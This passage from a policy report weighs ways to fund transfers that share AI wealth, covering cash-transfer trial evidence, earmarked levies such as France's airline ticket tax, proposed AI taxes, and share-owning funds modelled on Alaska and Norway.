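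This suggests that doubt about renewal can do harm before any payer misses a payment. The two groups had received the same amount, but the one that expected the payments to stop built less with the money. If recipients of an AI dividend thought the next election might end it, they might treat it like the two-year payments even if it lasted for decades.

The trial was too small to compare the paid groups reliably, although lump sums clearly beat two-year payments on the number of businesses and their revenue. The advantage of twelve-year payments over two-year ones was less certain. OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reported that lump-sum recipients did best, but their lead over the twelve-year group could be due to chance. Two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

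The ranking changes for outcomes other than business. Lump sums reduced depression by about half as much as twelve-year payments did, perhaps because people had risked the money and had no more coming. Children's growth measurably improved only in the short-term group, and exam results only in the lump-sum group.

The pandemic then tested how well each kind of payment protects people who lose income. Long-term payments had the most durable effects, according to J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya*, although no group received enough to fully replace lost earnings. An automation dividend would also have to protect people who lose income, so this result is more relevant to it than the business results are. But the result partly reflects timing, because the long-term group was still being paid when the crisis came, while the lump-sum group had been paid about two years earlier.

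The latest survey, a short phone survey in autumn 2022, found that people in the long-term group were putting much more into rotating savings groups, whose members pay into a pot and take turns receiving it. People can thus turn monthly payments into lump sums if they trust that more payments will come. Turning a lump sum into a monthly income is harder in villages where only 13% of households had a bank account at the start.

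The long-term payments should end around 2030, so the effects of twelve years of income are not yet known. GiveDirectly has raised all the money to finish the trial but has wound down its broad basic income programmes in favour of large single payments. It cites the early Kenyan results and other research in which 95% of recipients preferred larger payments to smaller monthly ones. In Malawi it is now paying up to 230,000 adults about $700 each in a $198 million programme (Knight, 2026, *The World’s Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*).

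### How long the effects of one payment last

The Kenyan pattern holds more widely. Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, combined 115 studies of 72 cash programmes and found that people consume more of regular payments and invest more of lump sums. After two years, a lump sum's effect on consumption had faded modestly, but its effect on assets had not. Where regular payments continued, their effect on consumption grew. Few of the studies followed people for more than four years.

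A longer study in Uganda gave young people about $375 each. Recipients earned more for up to four years, but non-recipients had largely caught up by the ninth year. The gap reopened in the twelfth year, during the pandemic. Men who had received the grant then earned 22% more than men who had not, according to GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026). Having a skilled trade had apparently helped them keep their income when others lost theirs.

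Some benefits of a single payment are permanent, even if later budgets are cut. TIME (2026) reports that infant mortality fell by 48% among Kenyan households that received GiveDirectly's cash in a different trial. But a baby born in the same village ten years later may get no help from the payment.

### Foundations that close and foundations that last

Philanthropists face the same choice with their fortunes. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion over twenty years and close on 31 December 2045. It had planned to close twenty years after Gates's death. The Ford Foundation has made grants since 1936 and has no closing date.

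A closing date lets the foundation spend more each year because it can use its capital as well as its returns. If investments earn 4% a year after inflation, $100 can pay $4 a year forever, or $7.36 a year (84% more) for twenty years, after which nothing is left.

Gates argues for spending sooner because urgent problems should not wait. His argument is strongest where early spending prevents later costs, as when a vaccine campaign wipes out a disease. A foundation set up to last can respond to unforeseen problems, but later trustees may use the money for purposes far from what its founder intended.

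An AI founder has a further reason to hesitate, because nobody knows when people will need the money most. A fund that closes in 2045 will have spent its money too early if AI causes most of its job losses after that. But if AI soon makes everyone much richer, money held back for later generations will have gone unused when people needed it more. A founder could therefore reasonably spend part of a fortune by a fixed date and keep the rest invested.

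A published closing date gives recipients more time to find other money than a sudden cut does. Organisations that rely on the Gates Foundation have two decades, whereas clinics that relied on USAID in 2025 had weeks or less. The foundation's closing date is only a plan, though, and Gates has already changed it once.

### Match the payment to its purpose

The choice depends mainly on whether the need will return after the money is spent. A single payment suits debt relief because a cancelled loan stays cancelled. It also suits start-up capital, which a business needs before it can earn anything. A government can also build a power line or a port with one payment, provided someone sets aside money for repairs. If a donor pays only for construction, the recipient may be unable to afford the upkeep.

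An income floor for people who lose wages to automation requires repeated payments because they have to buy food and pay rent every month. A $500 lump sum lasts about 22 months at the Kenyan rate of $22.50 a month, but a garment worker who loses a job at 35 might need support for thirty years.

Some of that worker's neighbours could use a lump sum to open shops, as many Kenyans did. But the Kenyan growth came mostly from retail, in villages where everyone had received money and paid work was still available. In a town whose factories had closed for good, new shops would compete for shrinking local spending. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether single payments could replace wages across a region.

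A single payment also leaves out the next generation. The average village in the trial had 249 people, of whom only 118 were adults eligible for payment. In the long-term villages, teenagers aged 15 to 17 were told that they would start receiving money at 18, while those in the lump-sum villages had no such prospect.

Timing can matter as much as the total. Niehaus and Suri (2024), in *Cash Transfers*, point out that where people cannot easily save or borrow, money that arrives when school fees are due is not the same as money that arrives at harvest. A recurring transfer could let people take a year's payments at once to buy a cow or a sewing machine. It should probably not let them sell their whole claim to future payments, as Russians could sell their vouchers.

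### One gift that pays every year

A payer can combine the two approaches by giving capital once to an endowment, whose managers invest it and pay out only part of its value or return each year. The payer makes one large decision, but people born later can still receive money. If the gift consists of shares in AI companies, recipients also gain when those companies grow.

The main drawback of an endowment is that it reaches far fewer people at the start. The table shows what $100 billion could do, assuming a 4% return after inflation, no running costs, and the Kenyan payment of $270 a year.

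| Use of $100 billion | People paid | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| Single payment | 200 million | $500 once |
| Twelve-year payments | 39 million | $270 a year for 12 years |
| Endowment | 15 million at a time | $270 a year with no planned end |

After 25 years the endowment would have paid out $100 billion and still have its capital. But 185 million people who could have received $500 each at the start would have received nothing. Paying the poorest billion people $270 each a year would require an endowment of $6.75 trillion, or about 5% of world output in 2026.

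Payments from an endowment continue if nobody acts, but some renewal decisions remain. Trustees can change who gets paid, and governments can try to take the capital. A lot therefore depends on how the managers invest the capital and who has access to it.

The payer must also hand over the assets at the start. If it only promises to contribute them over forty years, the fund could end up like IDA, with its obligations already fixed and a large donor billions of dollars behind on its contributions. Bonds backed by pledges can raise the money sooner, but someone must still repay the bondholders.

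A payer that cannot afford an endowment for everyone could start with the poorest, as the Windfall Trust proposes, and add capital in good years. If a later government or chief executive refused to contribute, the fund would stop growing, but the people already receiving money would not lose any of it.

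## Choose a source of money: levies and fixed formulas

An endowment needs a payer who can hand over a large sum at the start, whereas a levy collects smaller sums as firms earn money or customers spend it. An earmarked levy is a tax or charge whose revenue is assigned by law to a specific purpose. Unlike an aid budget, it keeps bringing in money every year unless someone acts to stop it.

AFME (2025), a French group that campaigns for the Global Fund, argues that such taxes raise extra money outside the state budget and so help France keep its commitments to international funds. But a legislature can still change the rate, cap the share that goes abroad or redirect the money. Some levies have also raised very little for reasons outside legislatures' control.

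### The airline ticket levy

Unitaid helps bring new medicines and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria to poorer countries. France, Brazil, Chile, Norway and the UK founded it in 2006, and its best-known source of money is a levy on airline tickets. France charges airlines a fixed sum for each departing passenger, depending on distance and comfort. The French ecology ministry's *Instructions for drawing up the "solidarity rate" declaration* (2026) lists rates of €7.40 for an economy flight within Europe, €120 for long-haul business class and up to €2,100 for a long trip by private jet.

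Few countries copied the levy. Leading Group (2023), a forum of governments interested in such taxes, lists eight: Cameroon, Chile, the Republic of the Congo, Madagascar, Mali, Mauritius, Niger and South Korea. Brazil pays an amount from its budget based on an estimate of what a levy would have raised, and Norway gives part of the revenue from a carbon tax. According to Unitaid's *Audited financial statements* (2025), France supplied 59% of core contributions to Unitaid up to 2024. The six African countries with the levy belong to a group of small donors that gave $23.5 million in total by 2019 and nothing in the next five years.

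France's payments to Unitaid held steady at about $93 million a year from 2020 to 2024, while Unitaid's total voluntary contributions fell from $225 million to $156 million. The levy may explain only part of this stability, because France had also signed an agreement to pay Unitaid €85 million a year from 2023 to 2025. In June 2024 President Macron reaffirmed support for the arrangement, which Unitaid (2024) called "a predictable and robust source of revenue".

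France ended the earmark the following year. A 2021 budget law requires any body that receives earmarked taxes to be a separate legal entity, and the Solidarity Fund for Development, which passed money from the ticket levy and a tax on financial transactions to international funds, was not one. The 2025 Finance Act abolished the fund, sent its revenue to the general budget and created a budget line of the same name worth €738 million, according to Focus 2030's *Understand current challenges regarding French official development assistance*.

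*Amendement n° I-1496 (Rect)* (Gouffier Valente, Berville and colleagues, 2025) proposed sending the same €738 million to the French Development Agency, which the law allowed because the agency is a legal person. The National Assembly adopted the amendment, but the government left it out of the final 2026 budget, which it passed under a procedure that avoids an ordinary vote. The government did lawfully earmark up to €270 million a year from the ticket levy for an agency that finances roads and railways.

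The tax now raises more than ever. A rate increase in March 2025 added €850 million a year and brought revenue to about €1.3 billion, according to the Direction générale de l'Aviation civile's *Initial feedback on the increase in TSBA for March 2025* (2025). That is almost three times the previous amount, but France no longer has to send any of it to the poor countries the tax was created to help.

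The replacement budget line needs a vote every year, and in 2026 the foreign ministry moved its other health and education contributions into it without adding money. One amendment published by the Assemblée nationale proposed cancelling the line. Another, *Amendement n° II-CF1829*, objected that France had postponed several global health payments from 2025 to 2026.

France has committed at least €150 million to Unitaid for 2026 to 2028, or €50 million a year, a cut of 41%, according to Health Policy Watch's *Unitaid's Opaque Leadership Search Advances Amid Plunging Budgets, Calls for Reform*. France's main aid programmes cut their multilateral spending by 42% in 2026. Once Unitaid had no revenue of its own, it therefore lost about the same share of its French funding as other international bodies. France's contribution to the Global Fund, which had also drawn on the two taxes, fell even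 more sharply, from €1.596 billion to €660 million, according to the campaign group ONE (2026).

### The Adaptation Fund's share of carbon credits

The Adaptation Fund helps developing countries cope with climate change. Its money was to come from the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon market under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned credits, which they could sell to firms and governments with emission limits. The fund took 2% of the credits and sold them. This required no parliamentary vote or donor pledge, so it came closest of all the precedents to automatic payment.

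The founders intended this share to finance the whole fund, according to the Scaling Community of Practice's *Mainstreaming Scaling*. But the price of a credit fell from more than €20 in mid-2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012, after a recession had reduced European demand and the EU had restricted which credits its firms could use. The fund's 2% of 100 million new credits would have been worth €40 million at €20 each but only €1 million at 50 cents. The fund has earned roughly $200 million from credits in all, most of it before 2013, and now depends mainly on voluntary contributions from governments.

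A second levy, meant to replace the first, sets aside 5% of credits from the Paris Agreement's new carbon market for the fund. In June 2026, however, Carbon Pulse's *SB64* (2026) reported that this money was still pending and the fund's needs were "dire". Governments had decided in 2018 that the fund would serve only the Paris Agreement once the new share "becomes available". SLYCAN Trust's *Matters Related to the Adaptation Fund* (2026) explains that they still disagree about when that condition is met. According to the Third World Network, the fund also needs a new agreement with the World Bank, its trustee, before it can sell the credits promptly.

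### Flu viruses and genetic data

Two other schemes are meant to raise money from firms that use shared biological knowledge, and the older one has worked. Under the WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, which member states adopted unanimously in 2011, makers of flu vaccines, tests and drugs pay a yearly contribution if they use the WHO's network of flu laboratories. The yearly target is half the network's running costs, which was $28 million when the scheme began. Firms have paid $350 million and the scheme has supported 86 countries, according to *15 years of PIP implementation*. That averages $25 million a year from 2012 to 2025, or about 89% of the $28 million target.

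The WHO cannot tax anyone. Firms probably pay because they need the network's virus samples and data to make their products, and because the sum is small for a large drug company. The sum is fixed in dollars, so inflation has cut its real value by more than a quarter since 2012.

The Cali Fund, launched in February 2025 under the UN biodiversity convention, asks much more of firms and offers them less in return. It applies to large companies that profit from genetic sequence data, including some AI services. The suggested contribution is 1% of profits or 0.1% of sales, but firms only have to pay if their own government requires it. By the end of 2025, the fund had received $1,000 from one contributor, TierraViva AI, and had sent nothing to recipients, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026).

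One year is too short to judge a new fund, and a payment from one large firm could quickly change the total. But companies can download the same sequences from public databases whether or not they pay, so a company that pays bears a cost that competitors avoid if they don't.

### Oil and minerals beyond 200 nautical miles

A coastal state normally controls the seabed up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and sometimes further if its continental shelf extends beyond that. Article 82 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, requires the state to share some of what it extracts from the shelf beyond 200 miles. The state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1% of the value or volume of production in the sixth year. The rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, then stays there. The International Seabed Authority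 would distribute the money, giving particular weight to the least developed and landlocked countries. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral does not have to pay.

Suppose a field produces 100,000 barrels a day and oil sells for $70. The payment due would be about $26 million in year six and $179 million in year twelve. If output had halved by year twelve, as it often does in an ageing field, that year's payment would also be halved. The payment-free years let an investor recover costs first, but they also postpone the revenue until the best years of production may be over.

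No state has yet made a payment under Article 82. The Bay du Nord oil project, about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland, could become the first to trigger one. If it started producing in 2031, the first payment would be due for 2036, which is 54 years after governments adopted the rule.

### Signs that appeared early

| Levy | What went wrong | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | Few states joined, and the French treasury took the money | A cap on the share for aid |
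| Carbon credits | The price collapsed | Dependence on one group of buyers |
| Flu laboratories | Inflation reduced the value | A sum fixed in dollars |
| Genetic data | Almost no firm paid | Free access for firms that do not pay |
| Outer seabed | Nobody produced anything | No producing site when states signed |

The clearest warning from France is the cap on how much of the ticket levy went to aid. The aid fund could receive at most €210 million a year, and the treasury kept the rest. The 2025 figures imply that the levy was raising about €450 million before the rate increase, so the treasury was already keeping more than half. Under a cap like this, growth in revenue above the fixed sum doesn't help recipients, and the finance ministry gets used to the money.

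The Adaptation Fund's problem was foreseeable from EU law. In 2009 the EU, whose firms were the main buyers of carbon credits, decided that credits from most new projects registered after 2012 would no longer count towards those firms' emissions limits. Anyone forecasting the fund's income could have considered what would happen without European demand.

These signs are useful because they appear before the payments fall. For an AI levy, a designer could ask what share of revenue comes from the largest payer, who keeps any surplus above a cap, and what a firm loses if it refuses to pay. Another simple precaution, drawn from the French case, is to make the recipient fund a separate legal person from the start.

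Nine states have joined a coalition to tax premium air travel, according to ATAG (2025), an airline industry group that opposes such levies. They are Benin, Djibouti, France, Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan and Spain. The coalition does not include the United States, China or the Gulf states, where many of the world's business-class passengers board.

### The Global Justice Fund

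The Global Justice Fund, which Thomas Piketty and other economists at the World Inequality Lab proposed in 2026, would be much larger than any of these precedents. It would levy its own taxes on the richest 1% or so of the world's population, on top of the taxes they pay at home. The Global Justice Project's *How to Get There* describes how the money would flow.

The most important tax at the start would be on wealth. It would begin at about €1.1 million, ten times the world's average wealth per adult. A person with €2.2 million would pay 1% of it every year, someone with €55 million would pay 10%, and anyone with more than €550 million would pay 20%. Owners could pay in shares instead of cash, which matters for AI founders, whose fortunes may consist almost entirely of stock in companies that pay no dividends. There would also be a tax on very high incomes.

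A fortune that earned 8% a year and was taxed at 20% a year would halve in under six years, so the tax would quickly shrink its own base. The plan allows for this by putting nearly two-thirds of spending from 2026 to 2035 into a World Sovereign Fund. The fund would buy assets worth about 60% of world output, or 10% of the world's capital, and its returns would then replace the tax revenue.

| Source, as a share of world output | 2026–35 | 2036–60 | 2060–2100 |
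|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Income tax | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Investment income | 3.3% | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The fund would pay governments "country dividends" of the same amount per head everywhere. At their peak in the 2030s, they would reach about €1,900 a person each year, roughly half for climate investment and the rest for health and education. Equal payments per head would be worth more relative to output in poorer regions, averaging 8.8% in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.2% in North America and Oceania over the century. Governments would have to meet targets for emissions, public services and inequality. The fund could withhold money from those that missed them, so recipients would still depend on its decision to renew payments even if every taxpayer paid.

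In *Global Justice Report*, Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) envisage a coalition that would go ahead "With or Without the US and/or China" if some states refuse to join. Such a coalition could tax its own residents, and perhaps foreigners' assets inside its borders. But many owners of the leading AI companies live in the United States, so if it refused to join, much of the AI windfall would be outside the tax base. Rich residents of member countries would also have a strong reason to leave.

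The proposal's sequence of steps is more useful than its revenue forecast, since no government has adopted the taxes. While revenue from the levy is high, it would be used to buy assets that provide income once that revenue falls. The first decade would therefore be the riskiest, because taxes would be at their highest and most of the money would go into investments whose benefits voters cannot yet see.

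### Profits, computing power or usage

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys the main ways to tax AI: taxes on profits, taxes on what customers buy, and charges on particular inputs such as computing power or electricity. With all of them, it is hard to decide what counts as AI. For instance, a search engine uses electricity to answer queries that may later help train a model.

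A tax on profits takes money only from firms that can spare it. But it is the least steady source, and a firm can shift profits on paper by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country own its patents or software. Competition could also shrink the tax base by lowering prices and profits, even while AI made the whole economy richer.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) models how much this leakage matters. It estimates how productive AI would have to become on tasks machines can do before the United States could fund a transfer worth 11% of its output. If the public captures 15% of the income from AI capital, AI must be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If it captures 33%, 3.2 times is enough. Going from there to full public ownership lowers the threshold much less. For a transfer of 5% of output, the thresholds at 15% and 33% capture fall to 3.3 and 1.9. The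 calculation covers one country and unrealistically treats all captured revenue as available for the transfer, but it gives a good reason to work on collecting an ordinary tax properly before arguing for an extreme one.

Computing power is easier to see because utilities already meter the electricity that data centres use. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to that electricity use. But a company can build its next data centre in another state or country, and more efficient chips reduce the tax revenue from each task.

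Companies can move data centres more easily than customers, so a levy on usage could apply where the user lives, much as sales taxes already apply to foreign streaming services. But users may end up paying the levy. French officials found that airlines passed most or all of the 2025 ticket tax increase on to passengers. An AI levy that covered users in Malawi would partly charge the people it was meant to help, so it should probably exempt poor countries.

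A usage levy can be a percentage of the price or a fixed charge per unit. The choice matters for AI because prices are falling fast. Suppose the price of a task falls by 90% and customers buy five times as many. A levy of 1% of sales would raise half as much as before. A fixed charge that began at 1% of the price would raise five times as much, but it would now equal 10% of the price, and firms would lobby to cut it. A formula that adjusts the charge once a year within published limits could avoid both the drop in revenue and the steep rise in the charge relative to the price.

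An AI levy could bring in steadier revenue by requiring each firm to pay at least 85% of its average payment over the previous few years. Ohio's utility regulator sets a similar minimum for large data centres, which must pay for at least 85% of their contracted electricity capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The fund would then need a much smaller reserve, though the minimum would collect little from a firm that went bankrupt.

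Faivre and Cen note that the US Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 votes. This makes an American AI tax easier to adopt than most AI regulation, but a later Congress could use the same procedure to repeal it. Payments would continue by default only until one party that disliked the tax controlled both chambers and the presidency.

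### Who may tax a multinational

A country with many AI users and no AI firms has limited rights to tax the profits that foreign firms make from those users. Under most tax treaties, it can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed presence there, such as an office. Governments have tried to change this in two sets of international talks.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed through the OECD on a two-part tax reform. The first part would let countries tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals according to where their customers are. It would cover companies with sales above €20 billion and reallocate a quarter of any profit above 10% of sales. A firm with $100 billion in sales and $40 billion in profit would have $7.5 billion of that profit taxed in its customers' countries. Negotiators published a treaty in 2023, but it has not entered into force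 and in practice cannot do so without the United States.

The second part, a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, has gone further, and dozens of countries now apply it. In January 2026, however, they agreed to exempt American multinationals from the rules that let one country top up the low tax a company pays in another. A country can still charge American firms the minimum tax on profits they report there.

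Some governments have stopped waiting and tax digital sales themselves, which invites retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and a small country that taxed American AI services could face the same pressure.

The other talks are at the United Nations, where developing countries have more influence. Negotiators aim to finish a framework convention on tax in 2027, together with a protocol on services sold across borders, which could cover AI. The United States walked out in February 2025. Chancel and colleagues present the Global Justice Fund as part of the same agenda.

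Neither process would create a global transfer by itself, because both determine which treasury gets the tax. Each treasury would then have to pass the money on, and France's ticket levy suggests that this may not last.

### One per cent of four companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are among the most profitable companies in the AI boom. The table applies a 1% levy to their results for the latest full financial year, which ended in December 2025 for the first three and January 2026 for Nvidia. Figures are in billions of US dollars.

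| Company | Net profit | 1% of profit | Sales | 1% of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 132 | 1.3 | 403 | 4.0 |
| Amazon | 78 | 0.8 | 717 | 7.2 |
| Meta | 60 | 0.6 | 201 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia | 120 | 1.2 | 216 | 2.2 |
| Total | 390 | 3.9 | 1,537 | 15.4 |

The profit levy would raise $3.9 billion a year, about 2% of the aid that OECD donors gave in 2025. It could pay the Kenyan trial's $270 a year to some 14 million people. The sales levy would raise $15.4 billion, enough for 57 million. Spread over the poorest billion people, the profit levy would come to about $4 per person a year and the sales levy to about $15. Matching all of 2025's aid would take 45% of the four companies' profits or 11% of their sales.

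Both totals include a lot that has little to do with AI. Amazon's sales are mostly groceries, household goods and other retail, where margins are thin, so a 1% levy on sales would take about 9% of its profit but less than 2% of Nvidia's. The sales levy would also tax some of the same money twice, because Nvidia sells chips to the other three. A levy on AI sales alone would be fairer but raise much less, and the companies would decide in their own accounts which sales count as AI.

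OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table, although they make some of the most capable models. A profit levy would collect little from them for now, and neither levy would apply to their shareholders' gains.

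## Choose a source of money: funds that own shares

A fund that owned part of OpenAI or Anthropic would gain as those companies rose in value, even in years when they earned no profit to tax. It could pay recipients from dividends or by selling a few shares, without new donations. But someone must contribute the shares at the start and someone must decide each year how much to pay out, and existing funds have had problems with both.

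### The case for spreading ownership early

Most sharing schemes move wealth after it has concentrated, while predistribution spreads ownership and opportunity beforehand so that less has to move later. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues for predistribution by working through the Windfall Clause's example schedule. A firm would owe 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of any profit between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A firm that earned exactly 10% of world output would give away about 18% of its profits. At 2026 output, that is roughly $2.3 trillion out of $12.8 trillion, or $280 for each person on Earth. The firm would keep the rest, and with that much money it might be able to overturn or ignore its promise.

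Shares avoid part of this problem. A company that pays a dividend on its founders' shares must normally pay the same on every other share of that class, so it can't easily reward the founders and leave the fund out. Yelizarova also considers a shareholder's claim harder to evade than a profit pledge, because a company can shift, hide or reinvest profits.

The weakness is that poor countries may lack the money to buy the shares. Malawi would need a fund of about $52 billion, several times its yearly output, to pay each of its roughly 21 million people $100 a year from a 4% payout. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests encouraging AI companies to list on stock exchanges, but that mainly helps people who already have savings. Its other ideas, such as pooled computing power and better digital infrastructure, could raise incomes in poor countries without giving them shares.

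Buying early would be cheaper, but Yelizarova points out that buyers would have to know where the value will end up. It could go to AI developers, cloud providers, chipmakers or the companies that use AI to replace workers. A finance ministry that borrowed to buy chip shares in September 2026 would have lost a quarter of its money by the end of November.

Most poor countries, then, would have to receive the shares as a gift or through the governments where the companies are based. In 2026 the largest of those governments began to discuss taking some shares.

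### The American plans of 2026

The most ambitious plan is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on large AI companies. The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, including those that reach the threshold later (AP, 2026). Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*).

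The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay more than $1,000 a year to "everyone in America", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the shares' average market value each year, or $350 billion at the start. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell any shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Sanders conceded that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

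These two rules conflict. Amazon pays no dividend, while Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia pay less than 1% of their market value a year. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per American. As half-owner, it could press for more. But even if those four companies paid out all their latest yearly profit, about $390 billion, the fund's half would be only $195 billion. Other companies in the fund would add something, though several lose money.

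President Trump has talked about voluntary stakes instead. In early June he told reporters aboard Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public". Industry supporters have discussed stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) covers a July report that OpenAI might give the government 5%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that other AI companies do the same, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

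A 5% stake in OpenAI would support a small payment. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion. Paying out 4% of that each year would provide $2 billion, or about $6 per American.

Officials had not decided how people would receive the money. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that Altman first imagined a cross between Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for American children that the government launched in 2026. But the law allows those accounts to hold only funds that track the broad US stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). Congress would probably have to change that law before the accounts could hold OpenAI shares.

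None of these plans has gone far. Roll Call judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Affected companies or their shareholders might also challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The White House had released no details of its own idea as of July, according to the same briefing. No AI developer appears to have handed over a stake by early December.

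None of the plans would send money abroad, either. Sanders says AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", but his dividend would go only to people in the US. OpenAI earlier proposed a public wealth fund that would give "every citizen" a stake, and said the returns could go to US households, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). Sanders's levy could even move wealth from foreigners to Americans, because foreign pension funds and Norway's state fund own shares in the companies it would tax.

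Congress could add a foreign share later. A tenth of the planned $350 billion would be $35 billion, equal to a fifth of all aid in 2025. It would also take about $100 a year from each American's dividend, and opponents could campaign on that figure.

A further drawback of government ownership is that it gives the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, objects that the same government buys from, taxes and investigates these companies. A global fund would have no such powers to misuse, though it might still hesitate to support rules that lowered the value of its shares.

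### What a fund can pay each year

An endowment's payout rule sets how much it pays out each year. Paying $100 a year to 8.2 billion people, nearly everyone alive, would cost $820 billion a year. An endowment with a 4% payout would need $20.5 trillion to cover this, or about 16% of annual world output.

| Fund | Assets | 4% payout | Per person, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, end of 2025 | $167 billion | $6.7 billion | $0.81 |
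| Norway's state fund | $2 trillion | $80 billion | $10 |
| Sanders's proposed fund | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $34 |
| Fund needed for $100 each | $20.5 trillion | $820 billion | $100 |

Paying out 4% a year is safe only if the fund earns at least 4% a year after inflation. A fund that earns 4% and pays out 5% shrinks by 1% a year and halves in about 70 years. Population growth also reduces the payment per person. The population of sub-Saharan Africa grows by roughly 2.5% a year, so if a fund for the region earned 4% and paid out all of it, the payment per person would halve in about 28 years even though the total payout stayed the same after inflation.

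The formula also determines how quickly a fall in share prices reduces payments to recipients. Suppose a fund worth $100 billion pays out 4%, or $4 billion, and its value then halves and stays at $50 billion. Payments under four common rules would be as follows, in billions of dollars.

| Year after the fall | 4% of current value | 4% of five-year average | 80% of last payment, plus 20% of the current-value amount | Fixed sum |
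|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

Paying 4% of current value protects the fund but puts the whole loss on recipients at once. The fixed sum protects recipients at first, but it would take 8% of the smaller fund each year, and even with a 4% return the money would run out in the eighteenth year. The two middle rules give families time to adjust, but they pay out more than the fund earns in the meantime, so in practice its value would slip a little below $50 billion. For an income floor, one of the middle rules with a cash reserve seems most sensible.

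AI shares create an extra problem because they pay so little in dividends. A fund that receives 0.5% in dividends and pays out 4% has to sell 3.5% of its shares every year. After twenty years it would own about half the shares it started with. If share prices had risen by more than 3.5% a year, those shares would still be worth more than the original holding, but the fund would have lost about half its votes. A fund therefore has to decide whether it exists mainly to pay people or to influence AI companies. Sanders wants his fund to do both, which is why the bill forbids sales.

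### Funds that kept their money and funds that lost it

Alaska is the most useful example because its fund's capital has been safe but the payments to residents have not. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund, whose principal the state may invest but not spend. The constitution does not protect the earnings in the same way, though for more than thirty years lawmakers followed a formula that gave residents about half of them.

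In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, leaving $1,022 per person. A state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the dividend every year, like other spending, and that the governor can veto it. A 2018 law limited the yearly draw to about 5% of the fund's average value but did not set how much of the draw residents should get. In 2025 they got $1,000 each. The old formula, which is still in statute, would have given them about $3,800. Most of the draw now pays for public services.

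Strict protection of the capital can also interrupt payments. Alaska can spend only from a separate earnings account, and the fund's trustees have warned that a few poor years could empty it. The state would then have tens of billions of dollars that it could not legally pay out.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians has given its members a firmer claim. The tribe distributes half of its casino profits to them under a written plan, and federal law requires the US Interior Department to approve such plans. A tribal council that wanted to cut the members' half would therefore need agreement from the department as well as from voters who receive the payments. But the plan sets the payments as a share of profits, not a fixed sum, so members get less when profits fall. An AI fund could also require outside approval for changes, provided the approving body had no use for the money.

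Norway has preserved its oil fund's capital with fairly weak legal protection. The fund, which was set up to hold oil revenue, manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Governments aim to spend no more than 3% of it a year on average, down from 4% before 2017, but parliament can exceed this guideline, as it did during the pandemic. The fund invests only outside Norway, which makes it harder for politicians to direct the money to favoured Norwegian companies.

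Norway also had a budget surplus to save. The United States runs a deficit, and Zuckerman reports that economists warn an American fund would in effect add to the national debt. The Trump administration dropped a broader plan for a sovereign wealth fund in 2025 partly over that concern, according to Semafor. A levy paid in shares would avoid new borrowing at the start, but a government short of cash would always have a reason to spend the proceeds at home.

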